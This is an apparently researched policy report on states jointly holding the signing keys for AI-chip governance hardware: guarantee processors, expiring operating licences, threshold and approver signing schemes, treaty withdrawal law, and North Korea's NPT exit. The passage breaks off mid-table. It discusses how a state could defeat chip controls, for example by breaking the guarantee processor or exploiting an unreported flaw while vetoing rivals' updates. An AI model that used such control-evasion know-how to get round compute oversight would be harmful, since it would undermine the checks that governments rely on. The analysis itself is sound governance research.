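# When a state leaves an arrangement that shares control of AI chip keys

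## How states would share control of AI chips, and what a leaving state holds

Large AI models run on specialised chips, which a few firms make and companies install by the thousand in data centres. Under several proposals for governing AI, a group of states would jointly hold the cryptographic keys that determine which rules these chips enforce and, in some versions, whether the chips run at all. The arrangement would rest on a treaty or something close to one, and states sometimes leave treaties. A state that left would lose its say in the arrangement but would still hold part of a working control system, and the chips in its own data centres would still depend on signatures from other states.

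No group of states is known to share control of AI chip keys, and no factory makes the chips this would require. The technical discussion therefore rests on proposals and their implications. The legal and historical discussion can draw on real cases, chiefly the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, and North Korea's announced withdrawal from it.

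### What a governance key does

The most detailed design is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of a three-part study commissioned by the British research funder ARIA. It would place each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with an auxiliary chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read all data and instructions passing in either direction. It enforces a ruleset, the set of restrictions currently in force on that chip. A rule might cap the computation used to train a single model. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secrets stored on both chips, and the designers could also have it blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently.

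Anyone who can change the ruleset controls the chip, so the guarantee processor uses digital signatures to tell genuine rule changes from forged ones. A digital signature is a short piece of data that a signer computes from a message with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but cannot use the public key to produce such a signature. The manufacturer would write one or more public keys into the guarantee processor during assembly. The processor would install a new ruleset only if the file carried a valid signature made with the matching private key, called the governance key.

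Signatures alone would not make anyone adopt new rules, because a chip's owner controls its network connection and can withhold an update or block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore make permission expire. Each ruleset has an update lifetime, three months in their example, and a chip stops operating if it receives no signed replacement in that time. An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission for a particular device, and the authorities switch the device off by declining to sign the next licence. Petrie and colleagues regard this as the only dependable form of remote off-switch.

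Designers could have a chip revert at expiry to a baseline ruleset, a restrictive fallback that always allows some work, such as any computation on a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, or particular workloads that the authorities have permanently approved. But nobody could reliably repair a mistake in the baseline once the chips had shipped. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the same study, think including a baseline in early versions would be very hard.

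The difference between a ruleset and a licence matters a lot when a state leaves. A ruleset is normally the same for every chip, so if the signers let it expire, their own chips stop too. A licence can name a device, so the signers can withhold licences from one country's chips while renewing everyone else's.

In another version of the arrangement, the chips enforce nothing and only produce checkable statements about the work they have done. A state that left would stop supplying these statements, but there would be no trouble over keys, which arises only when the chips enforce the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suspect that this milder kind of agreement would be more stable.

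### Two ways to divide control

A state that held the governance key alone could rewrite the rules for everyone. The obvious remedy is to require several states to sign together, and there are two main ways to do this.

One way to share control is to split a single private key into pieces called key shares. A fixed number of shares, the threshold, is enough to produce a signature, and any smaller number reveals nothing about the key. With a suitable protocol, each holder computes part of the signature from its own share and the holders combine the parts, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. A scheme in which any *t* of the *n* shareholders can sign is written *t*-of-*n*. If nine states hold one share each and the threshold is five, any five of them can issue a ruleset. The chip checks one signature against one public key, and the signature has the same form whichever five states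 made it.

The other way is to give each participant its own complete key and have the chip require a separate signature from each. Aarne and Petrie use this approach in their basic design. They call the signers approvers and expect them to be major states or groups of states. With three blocs, for example, a rule change needs three signatures, so any bloc can prevent it by not signing.

Both sets of numbers are illustrations. Aarne and Petrie describe the majority option in terms of votes and don't decide whether to implement it with a split key or by counting separate signatures.

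| | 5-of-9 key shares | Three approvers |
|---|---|---|
| What each participant holds | One share of a single key | One complete key |
| What the chip stores | One public key | Three public keys |
| Who must sign a rule change | Any five states | All three blocs |
| Smallest group that can block it | Five states | One bloc |
| If one participant leaves and stops signing | Eight remain and five still suffice | No rule change is possible |

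Blocking a 5-of-9 decision takes five refusals, because four refusals leave five willing signers. In general, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, where *n* is the number of signers and *k* is the threshold. Aarne and Petrie give the number as *n* − *k*, which would be four here.

Aarne and Petrie think major powers would insist on being approvers. Under majority voting, the other states could combine against one of them. They could, for example, adopt a ruleset that slows down a type of chip used mainly by one country, or try to force a leading AI state to share its technology. If decisions must be unanimous, however, the participant least worried about AI risk determines how fast all of them can act. Some states might still prefer majority voting if they could not tell in advance whether they would be in the majority or alone against it.

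One design can also be used inside another. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, and such a bloc might well split its key among its members. A country that left the bloc would then take a share of the key with it, and the bloc's key would stay in use.

### What a leaving state holds

A departing state holds four things that matter to the remaining states, and the first is its share or key. One share of a 5-of-9 key is useless alone, but anyone who obtained the departed state's share would need only four more to forge a ruleset, instead of five. The remaining holders can deal with this by re-sharing, which gives a new set of holders fresh shares of the same key.

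A complete approver key is more useful to its owner, and how much more depends on how many states must sign a chip's operating licence. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough, so that no government could have another's chips switched off without the agreement of all the rest. This is a sensible protection against abuse within the arrangement, but a departing state could go on licensing its own chips for as long as they accepted its key.

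A leaving state may also have a veto. In the three-bloc design, a bloc that stops signing freezes the rules for everyone. When the current ruleset expires, every chip in the arrangement locks or drops to its baseline, unless the design lets some of the approvers extend the old rules. In the 5-of-9 design, the other members can still approve new rules if one state stops signing, but they can then manage with only three of them absent, instead of four members before.

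The departing state also has chips on its territory. It controls the roads and buildings and usually has legal power over the companies that own the hardware, but it lacks the signature needed to renew the chips' permission to run. The chips keep running until the current permission expires. After that, the state must obtain a new one, accept whatever the baseline allows, or try to defeat the guarantee processor.

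Finally, a leaving state takes knowledge of the system with it. Knowing the design would give it little advantage, because Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source so that rival states can audit it. But a former member could know things that are not published. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of member blocs at the factories and having independent laboratories take sample devices apart. A state that took part in this work could learn which tests are weak, and might have found a flaw it never reported. Such knowledge is dangerous when combined with a veto. Aarne and Petrie describe an approver that finds a way around the restrictions on its own chips and then refuses to sign updates for anyone else's, which disables its rivals' chips while its own keep working.

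### The course of an exit

An orderly departure has five stages. The state gives notice, a notice period runs, the withdrawal takes legal effect, the remaining holders change the keys, and someone decides what happens to the chips on the former member's territory. The legal sequence is clear, but the chips operate on a separate schedule.

If a treaty copied the NPT's three-month notice period, a state that gave notice on 1 March would remain a member until 1 June. If the signers had issued the current ruleset on 1 February with a three-month lifetime, it would lapse on 1 May, while the state still had the right to sign or refuse the next one. Under the three-bloc design, its refusal could halt the whole arrangement a month before it legally left. The remaining holders would want to change the keys before 1 May, which would remove a member's authority while its membership was still in force.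 Unless the treaty settles in advance what each side may do during the notice period, both will have a respectable legal argument and an incentive to act first.

Everything above describes open withdrawal, in which a state announces that it is leaving. In covert defection, a state secretly breaks the rules while remaining a member. Aarne and Petrie use "defection" in this sense when they model whether such agreements would last. The defector gives no notice, so the withdrawal process does not begin, and it keeps its share, votes on rules that it is breaking, and continues to receive licences and updates. In an expulsion, the other members decide that a state must leave, probably against its will, and they cannot count on it to hand over or destroy anything. If inspectors catch a covert defector, the other members may expel it, or it may announce its withdrawal first.

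Petrie and colleagues also point out a slower route for states that can manufacture chips. Such a state could resume making chips without guarantee processors while the governed chips age. This would be a gradual withdrawal if the state disclosed it, or a gradual defection if it did not.

### How mature the hardware is

Some of the parts exist, but the guarantee processor in its sealed enclosure is still a design. Commercial AI chips already offer encrypted computing and can attest to some facts about their own configuration, and Nvidia's H100 has counters that track the operations it performs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) grades twenty mechanisms on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. It grades on-chip metering of computation, the category that includes the guarantee processor, as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible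 but has no working prototype. Overall, Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature.

Ansari relies on an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that enough of them would be in use four years later. A programme that had started in April 2026 would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Nobody has published a figure for how much speed a chip would lose if all its traffic had to go through a guarantee processor.

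Ansari also argues that governance hardware need not withstand every attack, as long as tampering leaves traces. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. This seems right for members that admit inspectors, but it gives much weaker assurance about a state that has left, because traces of tampering help only if somebody is allowed in to look for them. Once the inspectors have gone, only physical resistance protects the chips. An exit therefore calls for the standard that Petrie and colleagues set, an enclosure that can hold out against a determined state, which is harder to build.

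*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) has a similar limit. It compares eight proposed international agreements, of which four include kill-switches and three include licences that the chip's firmware checks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect control over monitored facilities to be technically sufficient, largely because the operator can cut the power to an entire site as a last resort. However, they deliberately leave out legal and sovereignty problems, so their conclusion does not cover a government that has just withdrawn and orders the operator to leave the power on.

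They also cite a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which it attributes 1.12 million to China. No guarantee processor has reached the prototype stage, so no governance key controls any of these chips. A state that joined an arrangement in the next few years would bring a stock of uncontrolled chips with it, and would still have them when it left unless the members had dealt with them in the meantime.

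### Diplomacy in December 2026

An arrangement to share control of AI chips would mean little without the United States and China. The two have begun to talk about AI but, so far as their public statements show, not about sharing control of chips. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that they had held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Two days later, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, counts the September session as the first round and gives 27 November as the date of the next. It is unclear whether that round went ahead.

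The agenda is modest. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reported how US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, described it in November. He said the two countries would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and would set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement from the talks.

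The US and China were moving apart on chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued new rules against remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing opposed them. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remained the best AI chip China could buy under licence. Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s while China built up its own chip industry. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

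At a press conference on 20 November, Trump said that the United States and China could set up AI safeguards together and signalled that the restrictions on chip exports would stay (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). He also conceded that China would develop its own chips if the United States refused to sell them. If China could do so at scale, it would have the slow way out that Petrie and colleagues describe, regardless of which keys it had agreed to share.

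## The legal right to withdraw: grounds, notice and duties that continue

A state that wants to leave an arrangement for sharing control of AI chip keys must first establish whether it has a legal right to withdraw. Any withdrawal clause in the founding treaty governs. Without one, the state must rely on the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make, break and end treaties.

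The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it is bound only by those rules that count as customary law, which all states must follow. In *Terminating Treaties* (2012), Helfer, a specialist in treaty exit, calls it an open question whether the Convention's withdrawal rules have that status. An arrangement that needs American membership therefore has a good reason to write its own withdrawal rules.

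### When the treaty has no exit clause

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a party to leave a treaty either as the treaty provides or, at any time, with the consent of all the other parties. Under Article 56, a party may leave a treaty that has no exit clause only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The party must then give at least 12 months' notice.

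Nobody could say with confidence how Article 56 applies to a treaty on chip keys. Its wording is a compromise among members of the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention. As Helfer recounts, Humphrey Waldock proposed in 1963 to sort treaties by type, so that states could leave agreements on technical co-operation and the founding instruments of international organisations, but disarmament treaties would continue indefinitely. The Commission could not agree on his lists, and the final text refers only to the treaty's "nature". A treaty on chip keys belongs on both of Waldock's lists, since it restrains a dangerous technology and also sets up a body to run shared equipment.

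Later practice has not settled much about leaving treaties that have no exit clause. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave one, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded that no party could leave, partly because the drafters had put exit clauses into comparable agreements and so must have omitted this one deliberately. The UN Secretary-General argued instead that North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although the UN Charter has no exit clause either. It soon returned, accepted that it had only stopped participating for a while, and paid part of its missed dues. An absence from a key arrangement would be harder to treat this way, because the remaining holders would probably have changed the keys before the state came back.

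### Breach and changed circumstances

Article 60 of the Convention, on material breach, provides a legal basis for expulsion. A material breach is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Secretly training a model beyond the agreed limit would surely qualify. The other parties may then suspend or end the treaty between themselves and the offender, but only if they all agree.

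Article 60's unanimity requirement fits badly with shared keys. In a 5-of-9 arrangement, any five states have the technical power to cut off a member, but Article 60 requires all eight others to agree, so a single ally of the accused state can block this. Five states that acted anyway would themselves be in breach. The Convention lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so the drafters could require the same number of votes as the cryptographic threshold, or deliberately require more.

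Article 60 also lets each member suspend the treaty with respect to itself if one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. This right suits an arms treaty, because a state that learns of a rival's secret weapons can start building its own. With locked chips, the right is almost no use to a state acting alone, because its own chips go on enforcing the old ruleset until enough holders sign a new one. The victims of a breach would therefore stay bound in practice for longer than the law requires.

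Expelling an offending state also frees it from its duties to admit inspectors and respect limits on training, because the treaty ends between that state and the others. Suspension may be the better tool, because under Article 72 the parties must avoid acts that tend to obstruct a return to the treaty. Permanently disabling the suspended state's chips would probably breach this duty, but re-sharing the key without that state probably would not, since the holders could later re-share it to include the state again.

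A state might instead plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must destroy an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations still to be performed. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that a likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members. But the negotiators of any AI treaty would discuss this danger, so it would be hard to call unforeseen. They would do better to cover it in the withdrawal clause.

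Article 61 allows a party to leave if an object indispensable to the treaty has permanently disappeared. The governance key could be such an object. If holders destroyed so many shares that fewer than the threshold remained, nobody could sign again. However, a party cannot rely on an impossibility that its own breach caused, so a state could not destroy its share in violation of the treaty and then use Article 61 to leave.

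These routes are also slow. A state that relies on the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties and allow at least three months for objections, except in cases of special urgency. If anyone objects, the parties have 12 months to find a solution. After that, either side can ask for a conciliation commission, which has another 12 months to produce a non-binding report. A ruleset with a three-month lifetime would expire at least eight times before the procedure ended, and each time the signers would have to decide whether the withdrawing state was still a member.

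### What survives the exit

Under Article 70, a state that lawfully withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty once the withdrawal takes effect. Rights, obligations and legal situations that the treaty created before that date remain. During the notice period, the state therefore still has all its duties and, unless the treaty provides otherwise, all its rights, including the right to take part in signing.

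Under this rule, companies in the departing state would have a strong claim to keep chips they bought lawfully while the state was a member. The remaining key holders would have an equally strong claim that they no longer have to issue operating licences, because doing so is "further" performance. The companies would then own chips they had no right to run.

The rule also gives secrets little protection. Duties to keep the design of factory tests confidential, or not to use an old key share, require continuing performance, so by default they lapse with the rest when a state leaves. Negotiators can prevent this by agreeing that particular duties will outlast membership. Bilateral investment treaties often do so. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* cites clauses that protect existing investments for ten, fifteen or twenty years after the treaty ends. A custody treaty would need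 similar clauses for key shares, knowledge of flaws in the guarantee processor, and inspectors' access to chips that the state keeps.

Unless the treaty says otherwise, Article 55 keeps it in force even if its membership falls below the number that brought it into force. If five members of a 5-of-9 arrangement left and nobody re-shared the key, the other four would still have a valid treaty but could not sign anything under it.

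### The NPT's withdrawal clause

Article X of the NPT is the obvious model for a treaty of this kind, and nearly every phrase in it matters. Its opening sentence gives each party the right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty". American and Soviet negotiators had used the same words in the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The Americans wanted an explicit right to leave, while the Soviet side held that every sovereign state had this right anyway. The phrase suited both because it grants the right while implying that states already had it.

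Under Article X, a party may withdraw "if it decides" that certain events have occurred. The departing state makes this decision itself, and the article does not require a court, vote or committee to confirm it. The events must be "extraordinary" and "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", so a trade dispute should not count, and they must have "jeopardized the supreme interests" of the country.

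A state withdrawing from the NPT must give three months' notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council. The test-ban treaty had the same notice period but required notice only to the parties. By adding the Security Council, the NPT's drafters ensured that a body with power to impose sanctions would learn of a withdrawal before it took effect. They also added a requirement that the notice describe the extraordinary events that the state "regards as" having endangered its interests. Helfer notes that the large majority of exit clauses require no justification, so the NPT is unusually strict in this respect.

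Governments and lawyers still disagree about whether anyone may reject the reasons a state gives for leaving. On one reading nobody can, because the phrases "if it decides" and "regards as" leave the judgement to that state, and a right to withdraw would mean little if the state had to persuade the others. On the other reading the conditions are binding, and a state that cites events unrelated to nuclear weapons, or cites no events, has not met them. A general principle supports the second reading. According to Helfer, an attempt to leave that does not comply with a treaty's conditions is ineffective, and a state that stops performing its obligations remains a member, possibly in breach.

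The second reading seems right about the form of the notice but much weaker about its substance. Anyone can check whether a state notified the Security Council and waited three months. But the drafters left the state to judge whether its supreme interests were in danger, and other parties can at most argue that it made the claim in bad faith. The Security Council can in any case act against a threat to peace under the UN Charter, but this power only allows it to respond to a withdrawal, not to refuse one.

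North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 2003, and diplomats have been able to tolerate continuing disagreement over whether it is still a party. An arrangement that shares control of chip keys could not leave that question open for two decades. Each time a chip's licence expires, the signers either issue a new one or don't, and in doing so they take a position on whether the chip's owner is still a member. If a key-custody treaty copied Article X of the NPT word for word, the signers would have to confront a dispute over a state's reasons for leaving within one licence period.

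### How much notice other treaties require

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), which examined exit clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties from the United Nations Treaty Series. According to Helfer's summary of the results, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. The clauses most often required 12 or 6 months' notice, and some also barred withdrawal for the first few years. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal provisions in 70 per cent of agreements in a later sample. Only about 6 per cent had no withdrawal provision, no escape clause (which permits a temporary departure from the rules) and no end date.

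Finke places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile among 86 of the agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. These are probably the treaties with an exit clause, since 60 per cent of the full sample of 142, or about 85, have one. Four months is therefore fairly short, but the comparison proves little because most treaties in the sample are bilateral, as Helfer points out, and many have nothing to do with weapons or dangerous technology.

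The treaties that Finke surveys individually are closer comparisons. The table adds the two AI proposals discussed below. It gives the NPT's notice period as three months, as the treaty does, although Finke's survey gives six.

| Agreement | Notice | Conditions on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | Minimum duration of about 14 years; no reasons required |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Extraordinary events; statement of reasons |
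| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events; statement to the Security Council |
| START (1991) | 6 months | Extraordinary events |
| New START (2010) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | 1 year | No notice in the first 3 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Extraordinary events; exit delayed during armed conflict |
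| MIRI draft | 12 months | Extraordinary events; help with certification |
| Finke's recommendation | 4 months | Extraordinary events |

The nuclear treaties have short notice periods by general standards. Koremenos's later work finds that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties with an enforcement problem, where members gain by defecting while the others cooperate, according to Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the same idea to free-riding on public goods. Arms control has an enforcement problem too, but a state that fears attack will not wait two years to respond, and the United States and the Soviet Union were writing rules for their own emergencies. A key arrangement would have both features, since members could gain a lot by cheating and would also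 worry about being trapped.

### Two proposals for AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty to do so. Its withdrawal clause, *Article XV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, copies the NPT's grounds for withdrawal almost word for word. A party may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice to the ISIA, the agency that would run the treaty. The clause does not mention a statement of reasons.

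The draft requires much more of the withdrawing state during those 12 months than the NPT does. The state must cooperate with the agency in certifying that, once it has left, it will be unable to develop, train or deploy dangerous AI. That includes giving up its large chip clusters or making them permanently inoperable. After withdrawal, it can still face the treaty's "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

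The duty to cooperate is well timed because it falls within the notice period, when the state is still a full member. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves any claim arising from a failure to perform that duty. But Article XV does not say what happens if the state refuses. It requires a departing state to cooperate but does not make certification a condition of departure, so the natural reading is that a state that shuts out the agency still leaves after 12 months, in breach of the treaty but keeping its chips. Making exit conditional on certification would close this gap, but the certifiers could then keep a state in the treaty indefinitely by withholding certification.

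It also matters who the certifiers are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's longer report (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. If either gave notice, the council overseeing its departure would consist of the departing state, its main rival and any states added since.

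Finke worries instead about a country catching up from outside an agreement in which the NATO states and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI model. If a country that had lagged far behind obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and started building a data centre to house them, members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead. A member that gives notice when construction begins should therefore be free when it ends. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and the fastest planned for a site of about a gigawatt is 12 months, so Finke bases the notice period on the shorter figure.

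Finke's argument is sound if, as it assumes, members cannot halt one another's AI development, but it largely fails when chips can be locked. Four months after giving notice, the departing state has a legal right to train whatever it likes, but its chips will stop working when their current permission expires. It already has buildings and power, but it lacks chips that run without other states' signatures. The time needed to buy, smuggle or manufacture those chips does not depend on how quickly a data centre can be built, and it could be many years for a country without its own chip industry.

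Lockable chips also give members a way to respond to the outside threat without leaving, which is a worried member's main remedy under Finke's agreement. Members who share keys could together sign a ruleset with a higher cap and have it on their chips within one update lifetime. This would not help if one approver refused to sign, but it weakens the case for making a quick exit the standard remedy.

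The remaining holders need a *minimum* notice period so that they have time to re-share the key, check that the new shares work and get any changes onto every chip. If chips check for a new ruleset only when the old one expires, the last of them may take a full ruleset lifetime to receive it. With a three-month lifetime, Finke's four months leave one month for everything else, including arguments about how to do it. MIRI's 12 months look more realistic, and locks make a long notice period safer because the departing state's chips keep enforcing the rules throughout. But a longer period also creates more occasions for conflict, since the signers must renew a three-month ruleset four times in 12 months, compared with once or twice in four months.

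Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversies over exits from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The Washington treaty let a single party end it, and Japan did so. Leaving the clause out would not clearly forbid withdrawal either, because the parties would then argue about Article 56 and the treaty's "nature".

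### What a clause on shared keys must settle

Besides the usual grounds, notice and recipients, drafters of this withdrawal clause must decide when the departing state's signing rights end. Article 70 implies that the rights last until the withdrawal takes effect, so a departing approver would keep its veto throughout the notice period. Ending them on the day of notice would let the other states rewrite the rules for a country that still has to obey them. One compromise would let the remaining approvers *extend* the current ruleset without the departing state's signature during the notice period, but not change it. The engineers would have to build this into the guarantee processor before the chips shipped, because the chips would otherwise reject an extension with a signature missing.

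Certifying the key change needs a different approach from MIRI's certification of the state itself. A departing government can hand over a device and swear that it kept no copy of its key share. Nobody can verify that no copy exists, but an inspector can check whether the remaining holders ran the re-sharing correctly and destroyed their old shares. The clause should therefore make the remaining holders responsible for the key change, set a deadline and name a certifier that neither side controls, perhaps an agency modelled on the IAEA. It should also specify what happens if they miss the deadline. The fairest default is probably that the state leaves on the appointed date anyway, since otherwise the remaining holders could delay its exit by working slowly.

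The drafters must also decide whether a state can take back its notice or put it on hold. Under Article 68 of the Vienna Convention, a state may revoke a notice at any time before it takes effect, and it may have honest reasons to do so. South Africa gave notice in 2016 that it was leaving the International Criminal Court, but a South African court held that the government needed parliament's approval first, and the government revoked the notice in March 2017 (see the case references in Helfer). If the other members of a key arrangement had already revoked the key of a state in this position from the chips, they would have punished it for a decision that its own courts had annulled. This is a reason to take reversible steps first and leave permanent ones until the notice period ends.

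Pausing a withdrawal notice is more dangerous than revoking it. North Korea suspended its first NPT withdrawal in 1993 just before it took effect, and in 2003 claimed that it needed only one more day of notice to leave. A state that could pause its notice could keep the threat of near-immediate exit indefinitely, while the others had to choose between leaving its share in place and removing a current member's authority. A custody treaty should let a state revoke its notice but not pause it, and any new notice should start the full period again. The treaty would also have to specify whether a state that changes its mind recovers its share automatically or only by a vote of the other holders. Automatic return is easier on a government in South Africa's position, but it would let a state force a round of re-sharing whenever it wanted by giving notice and taking it back.

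## North Korea's withdrawal and Iran's debate about leaving

North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, in 1993 and again in 2003. Iran's parliament has spent much of 2026 debating whether to leave. The two cases are good evidence of how a government behaves as it moves toward leaving an arms agreement, and of how little the other members can do about it.

### The disputed plutonium declaration

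North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. According to Carrel-Billiard and Wing (2010), it joined at the urging of the Soviet Union, which apparently would supply two reactors only to a member. KCNA (2003), the North Korean state news agency, later said the government had joined to remove the American nuclear threat and solve the country's energy problem. The NPT obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, but North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force only on 10 April 1992, more than six years after it joined.

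That May, North Korea gave the IAEA an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking it. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes the discrepancies they found. At Yongbyon, its main nuclear site, North Korea had a nearly finished plant for separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. It told the inspectors that it had processed fuel there only once, in 1990, and showed them the plutonium and the liquid waste. If this was true, the plutonium, the waste and the recorded history of the fuel should have matched, but the inspectors' samples showed that they did not. The IAEA concluded that North Korea might hold plutonium it had not declared, but could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

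The inspectors thought they could settle the matter at two other places in Yongbyon that seemed connected with nuclear waste. IAEA officials had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and seen what looked like a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it had an underground level. North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, invoked the agency's right to a special inspection, which can cover places a state has not declared. On 25 February the IAEA's Board of Governors backed him and told him to report within a month.

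### A notice suspended on its last day

North Korea announced its withdrawal 15 days later, on 12 March 1993. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise, which it called a rehearsal for nuclear war, and the Board's demand to inspect its military sites. Russia, Britain and the United States, the depositaries that keep the treaty's official records, publicly questioned whether these were extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject.

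Blix replied on the day of the announcement that the safeguards agreement would bind North Korea until the three months' notice ended. Four days later the North Korean minister for atomic energy answered that his country could not receive inspectors. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. On 11 May the Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to honour its safeguards agreement and reconsider leaving, but imposed no sanctions. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained, according to a United Nations account of the crisis.

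On 11 June, with one day of the notice period left, the United States persuaded North Korea to suspend its withdrawal. North Korea regarded the suspension as a unilateral decision that would last as long as it thought necessary.

Suspending its withdrawal did not restore normal inspections in North Korea. For the next year it let inspectors do little more than maintain their cameras and seals, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (the DPRK is North Korea). By December 1993 Blix was telling the Board that such limited access could no longer provide any meaningful assurance. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its five-megawatt reactor. The inspectors had wanted to check North Korea's claim that this was the reactor's original fuel, because an earlier load could have been a source of undeclared plutonium. The operators removed the fuel in a way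 that made this check impossible.

In June 1994 the Board suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the IAEA. The agency held that North Korea's safeguards obligations had not changed, since the safeguards agreement depends on membership of the NPT and not of the IAEA. North Korea held that it was in a special position and no longer had to let inspectors work.

### The freeze and the second announcement

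The United States and North Korea ended the crisis with the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994. According to NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and reprocessing plant, with the IAEA monitoring the freeze. In return, the United States agreed to arrange for new reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 megawatts and to supply heavy fuel oil in the meantime.

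The agreement postponed the dispute over the 1992 declaration. North Korea did not have to comply fully with safeguards until the key nuclear components of the new reactors were about to arrive, and by 2002 the builders expected to deliver them in mid-2005. The IAEA held 17 rounds of technical talks with North Korea but made no progress on the main questions. In 2000 it estimated that checking the declaration would take three to four years.

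The agreement collapsed in late 2002. In October the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons, and in November the international consortium building the reactors decided to stop the oil deliveries. Between 22 and 24 December North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment. It ordered the inspectors out on 27 December, and they left on 31 December, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*.

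On 10 January 2003, ten days after the inspectors left, North Korea declared the "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal in the *Official Statement of the Government of The DPR of Korea on Withdraw* (2003), reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database. UN News (2003) reported that North Korea's UN ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, said the withdrawal would take effect the next day, since all but one day of the 1993 notice period had already run. The government also declared itself free of its safeguards agreement and said it did not intend to produce nuclear weapons.

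The IAEA's Board referred North Korea to the Security Council again on 12 February 2003. The Council met on 9 April and expressed concern. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and five days later the Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718, 45 months after North Korea's second withdrawal announcement.

### Is North Korea still a party?

North Korea's declaration of January 2003 can be read in three ways. The table lists them, along with what each would have meant if the country had belonged to an arrangement that issued operating licences for its chips.

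| Reading of the 2003 declaration | Membership ended | Equivalent for chip licences |
|---|---|---|
| The old notice resumed with one day left | 11 January 2003 | Signers may stop renewing the next day |
| It was a new notice | 10 April 2003 | Renewals continue for three more months |
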